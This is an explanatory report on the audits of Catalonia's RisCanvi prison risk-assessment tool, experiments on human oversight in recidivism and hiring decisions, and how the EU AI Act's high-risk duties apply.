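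The screening did worse. It missed self-harm 1.34 times as often among women as among men, and 1.27 times as often among people under 30 as among older prisoners. A prisoner whose risk is missed may get no help. The screening also missed foreigners who reoffended 1.9 times as often as Spaniards who did, although that mistake benefits the prisoner.

So Martínez Cristóbal goes too far in citing the audit as proof that the tool produces more unjustified adverse results for foreigners, women and the young. But the reassuring summary also has limits. The table of ratios has no margins of error, and the smaller ratios for reoffending may well be due to chance in a sample of this size. Dribia also did not compare prisoners by income or education, but it found that people convicted of property offences got more false alarms for all five risks, which might indicate a disadvantage for poorer prisoners.

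#### The proposed replacement

Dribia's main recommendation was a new model built with Catboost, a machine learning method that combines many decision trees. On data kept aside for testing, the AUC rose from 0.80 to 0.89 for self-harm, but only from 0.71 to 0.73 for violent reoffending. The audit measures the new model's accuracy and explains which factors matter in it, but does not include its error rates by group.

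That is a serious gap, because Castillo's earlier research had warned of this problem. Songül Tolan, Marius Miron, Emilia Gómez and Castillo studied juvenile offenders in Catalonia in *Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness* (2019), and Dribia took its limits for acceptable ratios from that paper. Machine learning predicted reoffending better than SAVRY, the instrument experts use for young people, with an AUC of 0.71 against 0.64. But among those who did not reoffend, foreigners were almost twice as likely as Spaniards to be wrongly rated high-risk by the machine learning models, while SAVRY was generally fair.

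Marzieh Karimi-Haghighi and Castillo found much the same with RisCanvi in *Enhancing a Recidivism Prediction Tool with Machine Learning* (2021). Their models reached an AUC of 0.76 for violent reoffending and 0.73 for any reoffending, a small improvement on the existing formula. The models could easily introduce differences in error rates between foreigners and nationals or between younger and older people. A correction reduced these differences substantially, and the two researchers advise against using machine learning for this purpose without such a correction.

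### The adversarial audit

Eticas published its own audit in 2024 with Irídia, a human rights organisation in Barcelona. The audit was adversarial: Eticas worked from outside, without the prison service's internal data. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* describes two parts: interviews with prisoners and with people working inside and outside the system, and a comparison of public data on prisoners with the tool's risk factors. In *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds*, Desmarais (2024) reported for Euronews that the data covered 3,600 people released in 2015, the only public set available according to the Eticas team.

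Eticas concluded that RisCanvi is neither reliable nor fair enough. Prisoners often did not know about the tool or their own risk level, and had no legal support to challenge it. Lawyers and psychologists often did not fully understand it, and staff changed fewer than 5 per cent of results. Eticas also found what it called arbitrary correlations between risk factors, and inferred that the tool assigns risk inconsistently.

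Eticas's interviews are probably the most valuable part of its audit, since Dribia spoke to officials and researchers but not to prisoners. Its statistical claim is weaker. Eticas used the public counterpart of the CEJFE data that Dribia had, and in Dribia's version 855 people had no risk factors recorded. Dribia could fill many gaps from the prison service's files, which Eticas did not have. Dribia's reconstruction also shows that the calculation is not random, because the same answers nearly always lead to the same result, though the weights may be badly chosen and two psychologists may answer the same item differently.

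Andrés Pueyo was only partly right to object to Desmarais that the tool had changed substantially since 2015. The calculations for reoffending of any kind and for breaking a sentence are newer, but those for violent reoffending, violence in prison and self-harm still use the weights from 2010.

### Why the verdicts differ

Dribia Data Research tested only the algorithm because it considered the rest of the protocol outside its expertise, so its finding on bias does not cover how staff fill in the items or what a board does with the result. Eticas looked mainly at the people around the tool. An algorithm can have similar error rates for most groups even when the prisoners it assesses do not know it exists.

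Dribia and Eticas also applied different standards. Dribia compared RisCanvi's AUC with those of Compas and the British tool OASys, and found it similar. Eticas asked whether the tool gives prisoners, lawyers and judges enough assurance for decisions about someone's freedom. A tool can be about as accurate as Compas and still not give them that assurance. The two largely agree on transparency. Eticas criticised the lack of documentation, and Dribia recommended publishing the code and opening anonymised data to researchers.

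The Justice Department published Dribia's audit in its online repository but did not reply to Desmarais about the criticism. Dribia had also asked for a new model, or at least a review of the cut-offs, and for an automatic report on accuracy and bias at least every six months. In July 2026 Martínez Cristóbal described RisCanvi as still in use and took all the performance figures from Dribia's audit, by then two and a half years old. This suggests, but does not prove, that the department has not published the regular reports.

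#### How independent the auditors were

Martínez Cristóbal calls Dribia's audit independent, but its listed team includes three people from the prison service, two of whom, Camps and Martínez, had defended the tool in the press. Dribia's own staff wrote the report, though, and it contains plenty of criticism, so it is hardly a whitewash. The 2014 evaluation was even closer to the tool's makers, since Andrés Pueyo was one of its ten authors, according to the department's catalogue entry for an earlier report in the series, *Tasa de reincidencia penitenciaria 2008* by Capdevila Capdevila and Ferrer Puig (2009).

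Eticas was independent of the prison service but already had a critical view of RisCanvi when it began the audit. Its founder, Gemma Galdon Clavell, told Planas Bou in 2021 that the tool could contribute to socioeconomic discrimination by overestimating how dangerous some prisoners are. Eticas sells algorithmic audits, and carried out this one as a partner in DIVERSIFAIR, a project on fairness in AI, according to Women in AI's *Announcing the Results of the First DIVERSIFAIR Audit*.

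Castillo worked on prison data under an agreement with the Justice Department, which runs RisCanvi. They have also done joint research with the tool's creators, including Andrés Pueyo, and carried out the four earlier impact assessments with Eticas. Dribia interviewed Castillo for its audit and cites a technical report they wrote in 2022. These ties could bias Castillo in different directions, so they are not much of a reason to doubt the findings. But Pascual described Castillo's work as one of the few independent studies of the tool, and even that depended on the department's data. If the department released the code and anonymised data, as Dribia recommended, someone with no ties to any of these groups could repeat the tests.

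## Human oversight, impact assessment and the EU AI Act

Dribia's audit did not cover the staff, boards and judges who use RisCanvi's results. Human oversight gives such people the task of catching a system's mistakes and the power to overrule it. European law relies heavily on this oversight, and Castillo and various co-authors have tested how well it works.

Human oversight can fail if people always accept a tool's output (automation bias) or always reject it (algorithmic aversion). In a talk in Grenoble, *Human Factors and Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), Castillo described experiments with a game about drilling for oil and with predictions of reoffending, and concluded that users have to avoid both mistakes, with little room between them.

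Both mistakes are extremes, and records make it hard to tell how close anyone is to either. A psychologist who follows the tool in 19 cases out of 20 may be deferring to it or may independently agree with it. To tell which, a researcher has to know what the psychologist thought before seeing the tool's answer.

### Predicting reoffending with and without a tool

Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) collected both answers in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*. They asked 609 people to estimate the chance that a released prisoner would return to prison for a violent crime within two years. Of these, 541 were crowdworkers in Catalonia, and 68 were students and professionals from data science, criminology and social work, including Justice Department staff who use RisCanvi. Andrés Pueyo, who led the group that created RisCanvi,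 was a co-author.

Participants practised on three cases and then judged eleven. The cases were based on 23 of RisCanvi's items, and the researchers made up each one by mixing the features of similar prisoners, so nobody saw a real person's record. Control groups of crowdworkers gave one estimate per case. Everyone else gave an estimate, saw the prediction of a model trained on RisCanvi's items, and could then revise their answer.

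The table gives the AUC for the second round of crowdworkers and for all the students and professionals.

| Group | First estimate | After seeing the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers without the tool | 0.65 | – |
| Crowdworkers shown a percentage | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Crowdworkers shown a score out of ten | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Students and professionals | 0.64 | 0.71 |

People's improvement after seeing the prediction overstates the tool's benefit. The crowdworkers shown a percentage improved by 0.09 but finished only 0.02 ahead of those who worked alone. Portela and colleagues suggest that people who expected help put less effort into their first estimate. Few of the differences from the control groups were statistically significant, and the control group in the table had only 17 members.

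The model's AUC on these cases was 0.75, so on average even the professionals would have done better by copying it. That isn't a good argument for removing them, because the experiment used only eleven cases, which the researchers had selected partly to bring the model's AUC close to its usual level. More importantly, participants saw only the items that the model used, while a prison psychologist has also met the prisoner. The best reason for human oversight is that the human may know something the tool doesn't, and this experiment could not measure the benefit of that extra knowledge.

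Professionals were not averse to the tool. Those with expertise in criminology or prisons revised 37 per cent of their estimates, compared with 26 per cent for crowdworkers and 13 per cent for data scientists. Participants' initial estimates also moved closer to the model's over the session. They may have been learning from the model, but users of a biased model could learn its bias too.

Most participants wanted the human to keep control. On a five-level scale of automation, 48 per cent of the prison and criminology group chose the middle level, where the system suggests one option and the expert can give another. The level below, where the system offers several options and the expert sets the risk, was chosen by 38 per cent. Most groups wanted less automation after the experiment than before.

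The researchers also held focus groups with 13 of the participants. Professionals said they sometimes "compensate" a high answer on one item with a low answer on another, so that the final score matches what they think the prisoner deserves. The official figures, which show that staff rarely change RisCanvi's result, may therefore overstate automation bias, because some staff may have already overruled the tool while filling in the items, where auditors can't see it.

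### Recruiters and fairer rankings

In hiring, a common remedy is to reorder the list of candidates before a recruiter sees it, so that each group gets a fair share of attention. Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, tested whether this changes who gets shortlisted. Castillo was a co-author and the FINDHR project funded the work.

The researchers recruited 142 crowdworkers in Europe to shortlist candidates for ten jobs. For each job, they picked one or three people from a list of 10 or 20 invented candidates. The researchers made the European and non-European candidates equally qualified. The lists came in three orders: by fitness for the job, with Europeans mostly near the top, or with non-Europeans mostly near the top.

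When the order followed fitness, the two groups had almost equal exposure, but non-Europeans were still 12 per cent less likely to be shortlisted. The gap was 22 per cent when Europeans were near the top and 1 per cent when non-Europeans were, but it did not reverse. So a fairer ranking does change whom people choose, but an auditor who measured only exposure would have passed the list ordered by fitness despite the 12 per cent gap in shortlisting.

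The gap was widest where people relied most on the top of the list. There, putting Europeans first made non-Europeans 41 per cent less likely to be shortlisted, compared with 4 per cent where people looked further down. Small changes to the screen helped a little. When the page showed full profiles without a click, 27 per cent of choices came from the bottom half of the list, up from 22 per cent.

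A foreign name alone seemed to make no difference. Non-Europeans who had studied and worked in Europe were shortlisted 18 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for Europeans and 12 per cent for recent migrants. The recent migrants' profiles also described their experience in less common words, and raters who could not see names or employers scored these profiles slightly lower. Part of the gap may therefore come from wording, which could still be indirect discrimination.

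Crowdworkers are not recruiters, and they don't face the consequences of a hiring decision. But the researchers also interviewed 12 people with recruiting experience, and some had preferences similar to the crowdworkers'. Four looked for candidates who already lived near the job. One thought people from lower-income countries would work hard for less pay.

Fabris and colleagues recommend measuring who gets shortlisted as well as who ranks highly. They also suggest showing full profiles, hiding names and institutions until later, allowing longer shortlists, and telling recruiters how the software orders the list. Most of their interviewees had guessed this wrongly, for instance by assuming that the software ranked candidates by years of experience.

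### Whether a human in the loop is enough

These experiments suggest that adding a human is not a sufficient safeguard. People turned a fairly even ranking into an uneven shortlist, and they did not reliably improve on a risk model when they had the same information. A human can correct a tool's bias but can also add to it, so someone has to check the final decisions.

Training and authority probably matter more than the presence of a human. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) want risk assessment tools used only as support, by trained professionals whose institutions encourage care and accountability. They cite the 2024 experiment as showing that assessments are most accurate when professionals can overrule the model. This claim goes beyond the results, since the model alone had the higher AUC.

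Overruling a tool also achieves little if other people ignore the correction. Singh and Castillo cite a 2026 investigation in the newspaper Público, which reported cases where staff had lowered a high RisCanvi score and given their reasons, but prosecutors still quoted the original score to oppose release. Psychologists in the focus groups had similarly worried that judges would prefer the tool's result to their reports. The department could leave overruled scores out of parole files, but then judges would not know that the staff and the tool had disagreed.

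### Castillo's case for RisCanvi, and its limits

Castillo does not conclude that Catalonia should abandon the tool. In *Can We Predict Crime?* (2024), a short essay for ICREA, Castillo begins by noting that prison keeps people from committing crimes outside, but early release generally makes reoffending less likely. People on parole get support and have a strong incentive to behave, so a parole board that is too cautious can do harm.

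Castillo writes that RisCanvi is about as accurate as human experts, useful for making consistent decisions, and well regarded by prison officials. It also tends to be more lenient than they are. If people overestimate the risk of reoffending, as Singh and Castillo say both experts and laypeople do, a more lenient tool could correct that.

Risk tools are not always more lenient, however. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a study in which an American pretrial tool had a higher false positive rate than judges working alone, which made it unnecessarily harsh on bail. In Virginia, by contrast, a simulation suggested that always following a tool's advice would have shortened sentences but slightly increased reoffending. Castillo's claim is about Catalonia and should not be generalized to other places. Scoring is also not fully consistent, because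 staff who adjust the items can get different scores for similar prisoners.

Castillo then adds a serious reservation, which is that RisCanvi does not meet the safeguards the EU's AI Act requires for such tools, which the Act classes as high-risk. He does not say which safeguards it fails to meet. The tool was not breaking the law on this account in 2024, because those requirements did not yet apply.

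### What the AI Act requires

Article 5 of the Act bans using AI to assess someone's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling them or on their personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a criminal activity. A system that predicted who would offend using only age, address and personality would be illegal. RisCanvi also uses criminal records and supports a human assessment, so it probably falls outside the ban.

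It then counts as a high-risk system. A provider is the organisation that develops a system or has it developed, and Catalonia's Justice Department is probably both provider and user. The main duties for high-risk systems follow.

| Duty | Who has it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Provider | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and rights, throughout the system's life |
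| Data quality | Provider | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data and examine them for bias |
| Human oversight | Provider and user | Design the system so that people can understand and overrule it; assign trained people with the authority to do so |
| Registration | Provider, and public bodies as users | Enter the system or its use in an EU database |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies and some private users | Before first use, record who may be harmed and how, the oversight planned, and what happens if harm occurs |

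The AI Act's article on human oversight mentions automation bias and requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stay aware of it. The article does not mention algorithmic aversion. Awareness of automation bias may also not be enough, because someone can know about the bias and still not know which of a system's scores are wrong.

The impact assessment is the requirement closest to what Castillo asked for in 2021, when they said that RisCanvi should have had one. Registration would help public scrutiny less than it seems to, because law enforcement systems are registered in a section of the database that the public cannot see. The Act's definition of law enforcement includes carrying out criminal penalties, so systems used in prisons would be registered there too.

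The Act may also not cover all of RisCanvi. Its preamble excludes systems based on rules defined only by humans. RisCanvi still uses the experts' weights to calculate three of its five risks, so the department could argue that those calculations are not AI. It would be strange to exempt the oldest parts of the tool because nobody had updated them with data.

#### Building a better tool

Singh and Castillo tried to build a replacement that addressed several of these requirements, starting with the data. Someone may return to prison for a crime committed before the first sentence, so a return does not always mean reoffending. Officials had been checking this by hand, which was slow, so Singh and Castillo wrote a program that applies the legal rules and used it to label about 17,500 releases from 2010 to 2019.

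They then looked for simple scoring formulas that had small differences in error rates between groups and never raised a prisoner's score for progress in rehabilitation. Many passed, so the choice among them can be arbitrary. Two formulas can be equally accurate overall but disagree about one prisoner, whose release might then depend on which formula the department happened to choose. In a set of 78 such formulas, all agreed on nearly 70 per cent of the people in the test. For the rest, Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score from any formula, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant.

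This approach is more lenient than using any one of the new formulas, but much stricter than the present tool, RisCanvi. Among people released in 2019, it wrongly flagged 28 per cent of those who did not reoffend, whereas RisCanvi flagged 5 per cent. It missed 31 per cent of reoffenders, compared with 84 per cent for RisCanvi. For 1,000 releases at the rates in the test, the number of people flagged would rise from about 83 to almost 400, and about half of those 400 would not reoffend. A higher cut-off would reduce the false alarms but miss more reoffenders, and the department should settle that trade-off openly before it adopts any new tool.

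#### When the duties apply

The ban on prediction from profiling has applied since 2 February 2025. The duties on risk management, data, oversight and impact assessment were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as justice and employment. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), amendments adopted that summer moved the date to 2 December 2027. In the preamble to the amendments, EU lawmakers blame the delay on late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

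Tools that public bodies already use may have even longer to comply. The Act as adopted in 2024 gives them until 2 August 2030, unless a significant design change brings the duties forward. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), a chart of the amended dates, still lists August 2030. If this deadline covers RisCanvi, the tool could be 21 years old before it has to meet the standards that Castillo said it failed in 2024. Unfortunately, a department that improves its tool may also face the duties sooner than one that leaves it alone.

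The amendments also weakened a general duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently, but now they only have to support staff in developing that understanding. High-risk systems will still need trained overseers, but only once the duties for those systems apply.

In spring 2026, Castillo taught an introductory course, *Algorithmic Fairness in High-Risk AI Applications* (Castillo, 2026), at the AIces school in Portugal. It covered the Act, reoffending and hiring, with an emphasis on decision support for social services. The ICREA essay had already described RisCanvi as a model for other public assessments, such as those of child neglect and homelessness. The stakes in those assessments are also high, but a high score may lead to help rather than punishment, so errors have different consequences.

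#### What the Act leaves out in hiring

Hiring software is also high-risk under the Act, but private employers generally do not have to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment. They must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. The Act does not explicitly require them to compare how often each group is shortlisted, the measurement that mattered most in the experiment by Fabris and colleagues. A provider could therefore examine its data and produce a balanced ranking without learning how recruiters used it.

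Employers do not have to wait until December 2027 to check their hiring for discrimination, which is already illegal in the EU, with or without software. They can count who gets shortlisted without a finished technical standard, and even an imperfect count would show some problems that a check of the ranking misses.

### Impact statements for fairness researchers

Castillo has asked for similar scrutiny of their own field. *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too*, which Castillo co-wrote with Olteanu, Ekstrand and colleagues (2023), points out that fairness researchers had helped persuade major AI conferences to ask authors about the possible harms of their work, but that conferences on fairness and ethics did not explicitly require the same of their authors.

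They argue that good intentions do not prevent harm. Research on making a system fairer can make a harmful one look legitimate, or distract people from asking whether the system works or should exist. They consider this concern especially urgent for research on people with little power to exercise their rights, such as prisoners and asylum seekers.

They ask each paper to include four things:

- a positionality statement, on how the researchers' background and goals affect their approach
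- an account of the ethical concerns they dealt with during the work
- the limitations of their methods
- an adverse impact statement, on harm the work might cause once others use it

The last differs from the ethical account because researchers can treat their participants well and still produce a tool that harms others. Olteanu and colleagues also advise researchers to list possible harms separately from remedies, so that they don't mention only the problems they know how to solve.

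Their own adverse impact statement contains the main objections. More requirements could overwhelm researchers or discourage them from working on the subject. Positionality statements could expose people from marginalised groups to prejudice, or reveal a paper's authors during anonymous review. The authors accept that these statements won't solve every problem, and they give no evidence that any have prevented harm. The case for them therefore rests mostly on consistency, although writing one is a small burden compared with what is at stake in prison decisions.

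Singh and Castillo followed much of this advice three years later. They acknowledge that their lives are far removed from those of prisoners, and that improving a prison tool reinforces the existing system. In their adverse impact statement, they also report that prosecutors were quoting overruled scores. But they do not discuss whether a more accurate tool might make this worse. Courts may trust its scores more readily, which would make it harder for staff to persuade a judge that a score is wrong about a particular prisoner.
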